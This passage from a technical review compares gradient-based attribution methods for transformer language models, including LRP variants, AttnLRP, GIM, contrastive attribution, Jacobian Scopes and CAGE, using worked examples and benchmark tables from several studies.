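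Scaling a token's input vector changes both the token's value vector and how much attention the token gets, and gradient × input counts both changes.

Let $R$ stand for the gradient × input score of a vector, $x_i$ for the vectors that position $j$ attends to, $x'_j$ for the vector at position $j$ itself, and $y_j$ for what the head collects there. Ali and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_j, x)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

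Here $q_j$ holds the attention scores, which are the numbers that softmax turns into attention weights, and $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between these scores and the vectors, weighted by the attention weights. It would be zero if the scores were unrelated to the vectors. They rarely are, since the head computes the scores from those vectors. (The paper assumes that scores and vectors average zero, but the terms in its proof are covariances even without that assumption.)

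Suppose one position attends to two tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 1 and −1. The attending position's vector is 1, and each attention score is the product of that vector and the token's, so the scores are 1 and −1. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is $0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76$. Gradient × input assigns 1.09 to the first token, 0.09 to the second and 0.42 to the attending position. These total 1.60, more than twice the output. The excess of 0.84 is twice the covariance between scores and token values under the attention weights, which is 0.42.

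The second token gets a positive score although it contributes −0.12 to the output. Shrinking its vector would by itself make that contribution less negative, but it would also draw more attention to the token, which has a slightly larger effect in the opposite direction. The positive score is therefore correct as a slope but has the wrong sign as a description of what the token contributed.

A negative covariance would make the total too small. Heads in the same model can therefore get too much or too little credit. Ali and colleagues found that, for whole models, the summed gradient × input scores matched the output poorly. For a transformer that classified images of digits, the summed scores and the output were almost anticorrelated.

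### Softmax can hide what mattered

Attention can also reduce a gradient to zero. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, describe a head with attention weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) over three positions with values of (1, 1, 0). The output is 1. If $p_k$ is the attention weight for position $k$ and $u_k$ is the effect of its value on the output, the slope for attention score $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial q_j} = p_j \Big( u_j - \sum_k p_k u_k \Big)$$

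For each of the first two positions this is $0.5 \times (1 - 1) = 0$, and for the third it is $0 \times (0 - 1) = 0$. Removing one of the two important scores has no effect either, because softmax moves its share of the attention to the other position, which holds the same value. Only removing both changes the output, from 1 to 0. Edin and colleagues call this compensation attention self-repair. It affects ablation as well as gradients, so the two methods can agree and both miss something important.

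Gradient × input still gives each of the two attended tokens a credit of 0.5, because their values reach the output. The credit for directing the attention is lost. Suppose a prompt asks about the acting in a film, and the review calls the acting "superb" and "excellent". A head might attend to both adjectives because of the word "acting" in the question. The adjectives would get credit for their values, but "acting" would get none for directing the head to them, although a different question would have directed it elsewhere.

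To test whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues looked for cases where several positions contributed to the output through the same head. They removed the two largest attention scores separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking dataset, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, as expected if self-repair occurs. The experiment shows that self-repair is common when several positions contribute, but it doesn't measure how often self-repair occurs overall because it examined only those cases.

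Whether each redundant position deserves credit depends partly on how credit is defined. Edin and colleagues think each one does, and they use Judea Pearl's analogy of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same time. Either bullet would have killed him, so both soldiers are responsible. They would give no credit to a component that starts to contribute only after another one is removed. This definition is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the model produced its output. But for a developer who wants to know whether deleting one word would change the verdict, redundant positions should get no credit, and the zero gradient is correct.

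### Holding weights and factors constant

Ali and colleagues' repair is to treat every attention weight and every LayerNorm divisor as a constant in the backward pass. The forward pass is unchanged, and gradient × input is computed with the modified gradients. Implementing this takes a few calls to a function that excludes a quantity from the gradient calculation. The method was also faster, averaging 0.012 seconds per explanation compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient × input.

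In the attention example, the two tokens now score 0.88 and −0.12. These scores add up to the output of 0.76, and the second has the expected sign. In the normalisation example, the divisor stays at 5, so the slopes are 2 and 0 and the scores are 6 and 0.

The repaired method belongs to *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output score down through the layers by rules that conserve it. In a linear layer, each input receives a share proportional to what it contributed:

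$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

When the attention weights and divisors are held constant, attention and LayerNorm are linear layers, and this rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. The totals still differ slightly from the output, probably because the constant terms in linear layers absorb part of the score. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds that early versions, including Ali and colleagues', had no special rule for the non-linear function in the feed-forward block. Later versions pass the score through it unchanged.

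Ali and colleagues tested the repair on film-review sentences (SST-2), using a transformer with 81.3% accuracy that took its embeddings and tokeniser from BERT. In the activation test, they start with a text of only unknown-word tokens, restore the real tokens from the highest attribution score to the lowest, and measure the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. In the pruning test, they replace tokens starting with the smallest absolute scores and measure how much the logits change.

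| Method | Activation (higher is better) | Pruning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| LayerNorm divisors constant | 0.907 | 1.78 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 1.56 |

Holding the LayerNorm divisors constant accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the activation test. Holding only the attention weights constant barely helps, and on long film reviews it lowered the activation score from 0.920 to 0.911. In the pruning test, holding the attention weights constant does help once the divisors are also constant. The full repair, which holds both constant, beat gradient × input on all seven text datasets in both tests. Texts full of unknown-word tokens are out of distribution, but this affects every row of the table.

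In one review sentence from Ali and colleagues, the last layer's attention emphasised the name "eastwood", while the repaired scores gave it little weight and highlighted "best" and "virtues". They present this as a more general strategy for detecting sentiment, but it is evidence only that the explanation is plausible, since the model may have relied on the name. In another experiment, they applied the repaired method to DistilBERT and found that the names "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed its predictions towards positive, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed them towards negative. They did not check these scores by swapping the names, because they wanted to avoid unnatural test sentences.

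### Giving queries and keys a share

A head computes its attention scores by comparing a *query* from the attending position with a *key* from each attended position. If the attention weights are treated as constants, neither the query nor the key gets any credit. In the attention example, this removes the attending position's 0.42. Self-repair has this effect only in some heads, but the repair always has it, so the word "acting" can never get credit for directing a head to the adjectives.

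AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to restore this credit. Where the model multiplies two quantities, such as an attention weight and a value, each receives half of the score, which prevents the double counting in the product example. The attention weights' half is then passed back through softmax to the attention scores using ordinary gradient × input, and from there it is split equally between queries and keys.

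Because of that last choice, AttnLRP does not solve self-repair, as one can derive from its rules. In the example with weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the values and attention weights of the first two positions each receive 0.25. The softmax rule then multiplies these positions' attention scores by $0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.5$, which is zero, so the queries and keys receive nothing and the attributions add up to only half of the output. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule does not conserve the attributed score. They defend it on the grounds that softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output belongs to no input.

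Edin and colleagues designed gradient interaction modifications (GIM) to account for self-repair. GIM changes the backward pass in three ways. It holds the normalisation factors constant, as Ali and colleagues do. It halves the gradient at three multiplications: attention weight by value, query by key, and a similar product inside the feed-forward block. It also calculates the softmax gradient from attention weights recomputed at a higher temperature, which makes them more even.

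Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with the same values as before. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The third position, which has a different value, now has more weight, so the gradient terms cancel less completely. The method doesn't work if the third weight is exactly zero or if every position has the same value. It makes cancellation less likely, but it doesn't define each redundant position's share of the attribution.

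Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven instruction-tuned decoders and six datasets. They replaced top-scored tokens with a space and measured comprehensiveness, here as a fraction of the original output and averaged over growing numbers of tokens. These are the results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages:

| Model | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
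| Gemma-2 2B | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

GIM scores highest on every model, but its lead varies widely. The unmodified methods are also inconsistent across models. Integrated gradients scores 0.00 on one Qwen model and 0.48 on the other, so a good result on one decoder is weak evidence about another. All the methods in this comparison multiply gradients by the difference between a token's embedding and the embedding of a space. The test also replaces tokens with a space, which is fair to the methods, but the results may not carry over to other ways of removing tokens.

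It is less clear whether GIM works because it corrects self-repair. On BoolQ with Gemma-2 2B, the temperature change alone left gradient × input at 0.09, while halving the gradients alone raised it to 0.44. All three changes together gave 0.59. Adding the temperature change to the other two helped most models, but sometimes worsened the scores for Qwen-2.5 1.5B. On the fact-checking dataset, AttnLRP reached 0.61 for that model and GIM 0.51. Edin and colleagues say they can't establish a causal link, since a higher temperature alters the backward pass in several ways. They also chose the temperature of 2 using one of the seven models and two of the six datasets, so those results are not entirely independent of the tuning.

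### Do repaired scores find a known answer?

Arras and colleagues used grammar to test the methods without removing any words. Each of their Wikipedia sentences has a noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, as in "the key to the cabinets". The model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and the researchers attribute the difference between the two verbs' logits. The subject should score highest. The table gives the share of sentences in which one of the two top-scored tokens belonged to the subject.

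| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |

Repairing gradient × input more than doubles its success on BERT and GPT-2 and improves it nearly as much on Llama. The plain gradient norm does as well as AttnLRP on BERT, which is consistent with the gradient norm's success in the planted-token test. On Llama, the gradient norm is barely better than random, so results on encoders do not reliably predict results on decoders.

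Giving credit to queries and keys helps on BERT and Llama but not on GPT-2. ALTI-Logit, which extends ALTI and also holds the attention weights constant, scored best on GPT-2, at 0.867. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between models whose components are so similar. The test also assumes that the models rely on the subject to choose the verb form. They chose the right form for at least 92% of sentences, so they usually must rely on it. But a word like "these" before the subject also shows whether it is singular or plural, and a faithful method that highlighted "these" would lose points.

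Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, found similar evidence in a vision transformer by removing image patches in order of their attribution scores. On their measure, random scores got −0.023, gradient × input −0.003, integrated gradients 0.10, and a version of LRP that skips softmax 1.46. Their main concern is that existing LRP software needs separate rules for each type of model, so it can't be applied to a new architecture until someone writes them. They instead define rules for 47 basic operations, which covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 models.

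### When repaired scores disagree with removal

The most direct check on a token's score is to ablate that token alone, a method called leave-one-out. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several attribution methods with leave-one-out on BERT, using the attention mask to hide one token at a time. On film-review sentences, the average correlation with leave-one-out was −0.05 for integrated gradients, 0.08 for attention rollout, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for Ali and colleagues' rule. On long reviews, it was 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for Ali and colleagues' rule.

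The cruder repair therefore agrees better with the effects of removing tokens, at least on short texts. To find where the difference arises, the researchers replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with constant weights in only some layers. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, because it relies on a linear approximation that fails when removing a token has a large effect.

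They also found that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a programmer writes the model. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the equal split gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the model multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first. The function is the same, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, which ordinary gradients satisfy. In a small attention network without softmax, trained on images of digits, the scores from the two orders of multiplication had a correlation of only 0.79. Softmax prevents this reordering in a standard transformer, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

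However, leave-one-out is a doubtful standard. In the three-way product, it gives every input a score of 24, for a total of 72. It also gives zero to each of two redundant tokens, as in self-repair. In the paper's own test, which removed many tokens from long reviews in order of their scores, leave-one-out separated important from unimportant tokens much less well than either kind of LRP (3.14, against 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for constant weights, where higher is better). A long review usually contains several words that support the verdict, so removing any one of them changes little. Disagreement with leave-one-out is therefore a warning sign for someone who wants to predict the effect of deleting a single word, but it does not show that a repaired score is wrong about what the model used.

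### Credit for position

Models also use the positions of their tokens. BERT adds a position vector to each token's embedding, while Llama rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) object in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods assign no relevance to positional information. For BERT-like models, leaving out the position vector's share breaks conservation at the last step of LRP. For models like Llama, the queries and keys receive the score that belongs to the rotation.

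Bakish and colleagues support the objection with an example in which the query, key and value matrices are all zero, each value is a fixed constant, and attention depends only on the distance between two tokens. Existing rules then give both tokens a score of zero, which they call unfaithful. But the output would be the same whatever the two tokens were, so zero is the right score for the words. The example also leaves out softmax, which would make the weights add up to one and the output the same constant at any distance. The example does show that the rules provide no score for the effect of position, which matters to anyone who wants to score a word in its place and not the word alone.

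Their own method adds such a place in each layer and combines the result with AttnLRP's scores. The activation score rose from 0.779 to 0.796 for Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on film reviews. For Llama-3 8B, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next word. The gains are small and may not come from position alone, because the method also collects positional scores separately for each layer and discards the negative ones before adding them up. Without that step, the score on film reviews fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

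More surprisingly, positional scores alone did almost as well as AttnLRP on the reviews (0.771) and better on the multiple-choice questions (0.374). The rotation's score is taken from the scores of the queries and keys it acts on, so these positional scores may also reflect which words attracted attention, which makes them weak evidence that position by itself is that important.

### Does a repaired gradient still describe the model?

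A repaired gradient is the gradient of a substitute model that gives the same output as the original for this one text but responds differently to any change. Arras and colleagues note that methods that divide up the logit have to treat parts of the model as linear, while plain gradients avoid this simplification but explain only how the output would respond to slight changes.

Each kind of score gets something right in the normalisation example. The hidden state was (3, 4) and the output was 6. Gradient × input gave scores of 3.84 and −3.84, and the repaired version gave 6 and 0.

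| Change | Actual effect on the output | Effect predicted by gradient × input | Effect predicted by the repaired scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the first number to 0 | falls by 6 | falls by 3.84 | falls by 6 |
| Set the second number to 0 | rises by 4 | rises by 3.84 | no change |

The repaired scores correctly attribute the whole output to the first number, but they don't show that the second number reduces the output. The original scores do show this, but they underestimate the first number's effect. Conservation does not help to choose between the two sets of scores.

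A repaired score is best read as a measure of how much each token's content added to the logit, given the attention weights and normalisation divisors the model computed for this text. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but it leaves out why the model attended where it did. It also isn't guaranteed to predict the effect of editing the text, because the model would then compute new weights and divisors.

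Even so, the repaired scores predicted the effect of hiding single tokens in BERT much better than integrated gradients did, although integrated gradients uses the model's true gradients. Repaired scores should be preferred because they do well in this kind of test on the model being studied, not because they add up. Anyone who reports them should also say which quantities the backward pass held constant, because that choice can change the sign of a token's score.

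## How do these methods perform on models that generate text?

A sentiment classifier makes a single choice among a few classes, while a text generator produces many tokens, choosing each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands and adding it to the input for the next. Prompts can also be very long. Inputs averaged 12,374 tokens on GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents that Tan and colleagues studied.

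The size of the vocabulary changes what a heat map shows. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) reports that gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the token immediately before the prediction. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The word "cabinet" completes a noun phrase, so a verb is likely to follow, and the logits of "are", "is" and many other verbs rise. A heat map for the logit of "are" therefore mostly shows why the model produced a verb, when the user probably wanted to know why the verb was plural.

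### Why this token and not that one?

Yin and Neubig's solution is *contrastive attribution*, which explains why the model chose one token instead of a particular alternative, called the foil. It differentiates the difference between their logits:

$$g_i^{*} = \nabla_{x_i}\,(z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{foil}})$$

The gradient norm and gradient × input then use $g_i^{*}$ in place of the ordinary gradient. Suppose "keys" has a gradient × input score of 0.9 for "are" and −0.6 for "is", while "cabinet" scores 2.4 for "are" and 2.5 for "is". For "are" alone, "cabinet" ranks first. Subtracting the "is" scores from the "are" scores gives contrastive scores of 1.5 for "keys" and −0.1 for "cabinet".

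Contrastive scores also avoid the main drawbacks of logits and probabilities. An amount added to every logit cancels out, and the gradient does not necessarily shrink when the model is confident. However, the scores depend on the foil, which someone has to choose. Comparing "are" with "is" measures something different from comparing "are" with "were".

### Explaining failures on real benchmarks

Tan and colleagues applied contrastive attribution to questions that small Qwen3 models got wrong. As the target, they looked for the earliest token at which each output went wrong. Four large language models each proposed a token, and people checked the proposals. Replacing the target with the foil had to put the model back on a correct path. The target's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes the target at least 2.7 times as probable. They computed the scores with AttnLRP,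 one of the repaired versions of gradient × input.

Most failures did not meet these conditions. Suitable pairs existed for 17.0% of the agent failures, 19.6% of the coding failures, 20.8% of the instruction-following failures and 40.7% of the mathematics failures. The most common obstacle was that no single replacement token corrected the answer.

In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbade commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The attribution contrasted the comma with the word "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its score showed this effect clearly only in the larger Qwen3-4B. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's error underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

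Predictions in mathematics were much harder to explain. After writing that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4, Qwen3-0.6B gave 0 a higher probability than the correct next digit, 1. A heat map can show that the model used the right numbers, but it doesn't show the calculation, which is where the mistake was.

Tan and colleagues analysed 57 failures in instruction-following, coding and mathematics, and the input heat map explained 34 of them (60%). They describe the 57 as all the suitable cases from the three benchmarks, but their percentages imply about 145 suitable cases, so the exact rate is uncertain. If 60% is typical, the heat map explained about one in seven of all the failures on those benchmarks, because most had no suitable pair.

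For the harder cases, they also traced the scores through the model's hidden states. In the first round of labelling, the heat map or this trace explained 18 of 21 instruction-following failures and 12 of 19 coding failures, but only 5 of 16 mathematics failures.

"Explained" here means two people looked at the scores and saw a reason for the mistake, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. The two annotators initially agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88% of 34 coding cases.

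A separate test on 60 failures did not depend on their judgement. Tan and colleagues masked the top-scored tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with Ali and colleagues' simpler repair, and 3.7 with the plain gradient. The result favours the repaired methods, but any change away from the wrong token counted as a success, even if the new token was also wrong. The test did not include a random ranking, which would have shown how many tokens it takes to cause such a change when they are masked in arbitrary order.

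Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. When a larger model corrected a mistake, the scores for the instruction, the task description and the answer so far all shifted towards the correct token. They interpret this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. The overall shift is weak evidence, though, because AttnLRP scores roughly add up to the logit difference, which must change sign when the model corrects its choice. The part of the shift that occurred in the instruction's tokens is more informative.

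### Explaining the whole distribution

A contrast between two tokens is less useful when many continuations are acceptable, as in translation. *Jacobian Scopes* offers a way to explain other properties of the prediction with a single backward pass. Let $y$ be the last hidden state after the final normalisation, and let $J_i = \partial y / \partial x_i$ be the matrix of its slopes with respect to the embedding of token $i$. The influence of that token is

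$$\text{Influence}_i = \lVert v^{\top} J_i \rVert_2$$

where $v$ is a direction in the space of hidden states. This is the gradient norm of the single number $v^{\top} y$, with $v$ held constant. The choice of $v$ determines what the score explains.

If $v$ is the row of the output matrix $W$ for a chosen token, then $v^{\top} y$ is that token's logit. The score, which the paper calls Semantic Scope, is the ordinary gradient norm in this case.

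**The whole distribution.** Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement of $y$ changes the next-token probabilities most. The size of that change depends on the matrix

$$F = W^{\top}\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)\,W$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities, and $v$ is the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. If only two tokens were possible, $F$ would have a single relevant direction, the difference between their two rows of $W$. Fisher Scope would then rank the input tokens exactly as the contrastive gradient norm does. With more tokens, it can be seen as choosing the most important contrast automatically.

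One direction leaves out much of the distribution. On story passages, it accounted for about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues. Even so, using 256 directions, which needed 256 backward passes, barely improved the results on a removal test.

The logits are $Wy$, so lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies them all by the same factor and makes the model's prediction more confident. If there are only two possible next tokens, logits of 2 and 0 give the first a probability of 88%, while logits of 4 and 0 give it 98%. Temperature Scope sets $v = y / \lVert y \rVert$ to measure how strongly each input token can change the length of $y$.

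In models like Llama, RMSNorm fixes the length of the last hidden state before a learned scale multiplies each entry. If all the learned scales were equal, the length of $y$ could hardly change and every token would score almost zero. Temperature Scope therefore relies on differences between the scales, which may not capture everything that affects confidence.

### Results on six models

*Jacobian Scopes* tests these scores on two tasks with 1,000 passages each. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage that requires broad context. In the other, it predicts the last word of a German passage's English translation. The test replaces the top-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combines the resulting changes in the correct word's log-probability. More negative numbers are better.

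| Model | Story: integrated gradients | Story: gradient × input | Story: Fisher Scope | Translation: integrated gradients | Translation: gradient × input | Translation: Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.32 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.08 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.77 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.38 |
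| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.41 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.81 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.20 |

Random rankings scored between −0.18 and −0.42, so every method found tokens that mattered. The paper reports that its scores significantly beat the best comparison method in 10 of the 12 settings. However, it compares the best of three Scopes with the better of two other methods in each setting, which favours the Scopes, and most of the differences are small. The test uses the L2 norm of the products for gradient × input, and also takes a norm for integrated gradients.

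Fisher Scope does surprisingly well, given that it has no information about which word the test will measure. The paper suggests that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones the model's likely predictions depend on. This would be useful in open-ended generation, where there may be no single correct word to explain.

The most striking differences involve integrated gradients, which does much worse than gradient × input on Llama-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B, about the same on both Qwen models, and better on translation with Gemma-3 4B. But the Gemma results depend on how the test removes tokens. When the test replaces them with a padding embedding instead of zeros, the two methods score within 0.01 of each other in all four Gemma settings. On Llama-3.2 3B the gap remains, at −0.77 against −1.32 on stories and −0.70 against −1.02 on translation. So only the Llama gap is good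 evidence that the methods differ.

### What goes wrong on the path

According to *Jacobian Scopes*, this happens because much of the path from zero vectors to the real text is out of distribution. In one example, Llama-3.2 1B predicts "liberal", apparently because of the word "Columbia". The gradient norm highlights "Columbia", but integrated gradients puts much of its weight on the first few tokens.

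They then plotted the gradients at several points along the path. About 1% of the way along, where the text is almost blank, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest positions, which they attribute to attention sinks. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. "Columbia" stood out only near the real text. When the gradients are averaged over the path, the large ones near the start can outweigh the more meaningful ones near the end.

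This explanation is convincing for one sentence, but it doesn't explain why the two methods tie on Qwen, where the path also starts from zeros. The removal test used 20 steps, the first at 5% of the way along the path, so it never sampled the point at 1% where the distortion was clear. The distortion may extend to 5%, but 20 steps is also the bottom of the range that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends. A run with several hundred steps would help show whether the problem is the path itself or a poor approximation of the integral.

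### Finding the example that mattered

Text-generating models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt without further training, which is called in-context learning. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Datta, Wang and colleagues, reaches a much more favourable conclusion about integrated gradients, finding that the method's scores reliably capture how much each example influences the prediction. Later examples generally scored higher, which agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients.

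Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, found almost the opposite. They built prompts in which all the examples but one fit two rules. For instance, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which could mean adding two letters or doubling the number. The remaining example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", fits only the rule of adding two. The model then has to complete "i". If it correctly answers "iii", the decisive example should have one of the two highest scores, since the model needs to compare it with at least one other example.

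Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, after fine-tuning each one to do the tasks. Among the gradient-based methods, the gradient norm usually did best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zero vectors to padding tokens made the method do even worse on Gemma-2 2B. Their explanation, which resembles the one in *Jacobian Scopes*, is that a point halfway between zero and the prompt may no longer describe the same task, so the gradient there explains something else.

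The comparison was not quite equal, however. Ye and colleagues used contrastive scores for the gradient norm and gradient × input, with the answer under the wrong rule as the foil, but used only the probability of the correct answer for integrated gradients. A token that raised the probability of both answers could therefore get a high score from integrated gradients but not from the other two methods. This may explain some of the poor results for integrated gradients.

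The decisive example also matters less often than the design requires. In one task, the rule was either to pick the letter in a certain position or to pick the odd one out. With the decisive example removed, Gemma-2 2B still answered 98.0% of questions correctly when position was the rule, but only 0.5% when the rule was to pick the odd one out. The model evidently picks by position by default, so a faithful method could reasonably give the decisive example a low score for about half of the questions. This affects every method, so the ranking of methods is more informative than their absolute accuracy.

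The two studies also tested different things. Datta and colleagues tested whether scores follow the influence of examples in general. Later examples tend to have more influence, so a method that simply gives later tokens higher scores would be partly right. Ye and colleagues put the decisive example at a random position after the first, so favouring later tokens helps little. In their simplest task, which only requires recalling a value from the prompt, integrated gradients did better when the relevant example came near the end. Integrated gradients may therefore capture the broad pattern of influence but still miss the one example that determines the answer.

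Ye and colleagues' test is more relevant for someone who wants to find that example. Its result also fits the Llama results in *Jacobian Scopes* and Edin and colleagues' finding, when they tested GIM, that results for integrated gradients varied widely between decoders. A zero baseline is hard to recommend as a default for decoders, but the gradient norm is not a safe replacement everywhere, since no method worked well on three of Ye and colleagues' tasks.

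### Following a chain of reasoning

The scores so far have been for a single output token, but users often want to explain a whole sentence or a final answer. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so adding up the gradient × input scores for each token gives the score for the whole sentence.

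This sum leaves out an important part of the prompt's influence, which passes through the tokens the model has already generated. Suppose a prompt says "A shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens. It sells 5 pens. How many are left?" The model first writes "There are 12 pens" and then "7 pens are left". When it produces the 7, it can read the 12 from its own earlier output and may hardly use the sentence about boxes. A gradient with respect to the prompt then gives that sentence little credit, although the 12 came from it. The backward pass cannot trace the 12 back to the prompt, because choosing a token is a discrete step and the model looks up the embedding for "12" as if a person had typed it.

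Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, restore the missing connection with a method called CAGE. They score each generated sentence against everything before it, including earlier generated sentences. They set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to one. The results form a matrix $A$, in which the rows for prompt sentences are zero. Total influence is then

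$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ holds the direct influences, $A^2$ those that pass through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because text can only influence what comes after it. This is similar to attention rollout, but it multiplies influences across generated sentences instead of layers.

In the pen example, suppose "There are 12 pens" gets 0.9 of its score from the boxes sentence and 0.1 from the sales sentence. Suppose also that the final answer gets 0.1 directly from the boxes sentence, 0.3 directly from the sales sentence, and 0.6 from "There are 12 pens". By direct scores alone, the sales sentence is three times as important as the boxes sentence. When we add their indirect contributions through "There are 12 pens", the boxes sentence gets $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$ and the sales sentence gets $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$.

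Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. They measured coverage, the fraction of necessary sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The table compares direct scores with CAGE, first using underlying scores from integrated gradients and then using scores from removing one sentence at a time.

| Model | Integrated gradients, direct | Integrated gradients, CAGE | Sentence removal, direct | Sentence removal, CAGE |
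|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.237 | 0.420 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.262 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 | 0.191 | 0.442 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.230 | 0.425 |

The paper reports an average gain of 40%, but most of that comes from methods that remove or replace text. With integrated gradients, coverage improved on two models and fell very slightly on the other two. The measure is also higher when scores are evenly spread, and adding up many indirect routes tends to even them out. If a model relies on one necessary sentence more than another, a faithful attribution would lose points.

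CAGE did better than direct scores in all 120 comparisons on tests that removed high-scoring prompt sentences. On the simpler of two measures, it improved integrated gradients by 1% to 18% and sentence removal by 7% to 26%. The underlying method often mattered more than adding CAGE's graph. For Llama 3 8B on the arithmetic problems, where lower scores are better, sentence removal without CAGE scored 0.285 and integrated gradients with CAGE scored 0.412. That comparison favours sentence removal because the test also removes sentences.

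Setting negative scores to zero is a more serious limitation for some uses. In the itinerary example, if the model followed the instruction, "commas" would get a negative score for the comma's logit. CAGE would discard that score, which is the evidence that the instruction worked. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and left out the division, the scores grew out of control along the chain and the results on the removal tests were worse.

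The graph is also expensive, because it needs scores for every generated token. With 20-step integrated gradients, a 200-token answer takes 4,000 backward passes.

### Small models and large ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. *Jacobian Scopes* tests models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion, and Walker and Ewetz used 3 to 8 billion, with one additional experiment at 14 billion. The largest model in any of these studies is the 27-billion-parameter Gemma that Ye and colleagues tested, which is a fifteenth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. One reason is memory use, and Basu and Chakraborty left out integrated gradients for models with 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory.

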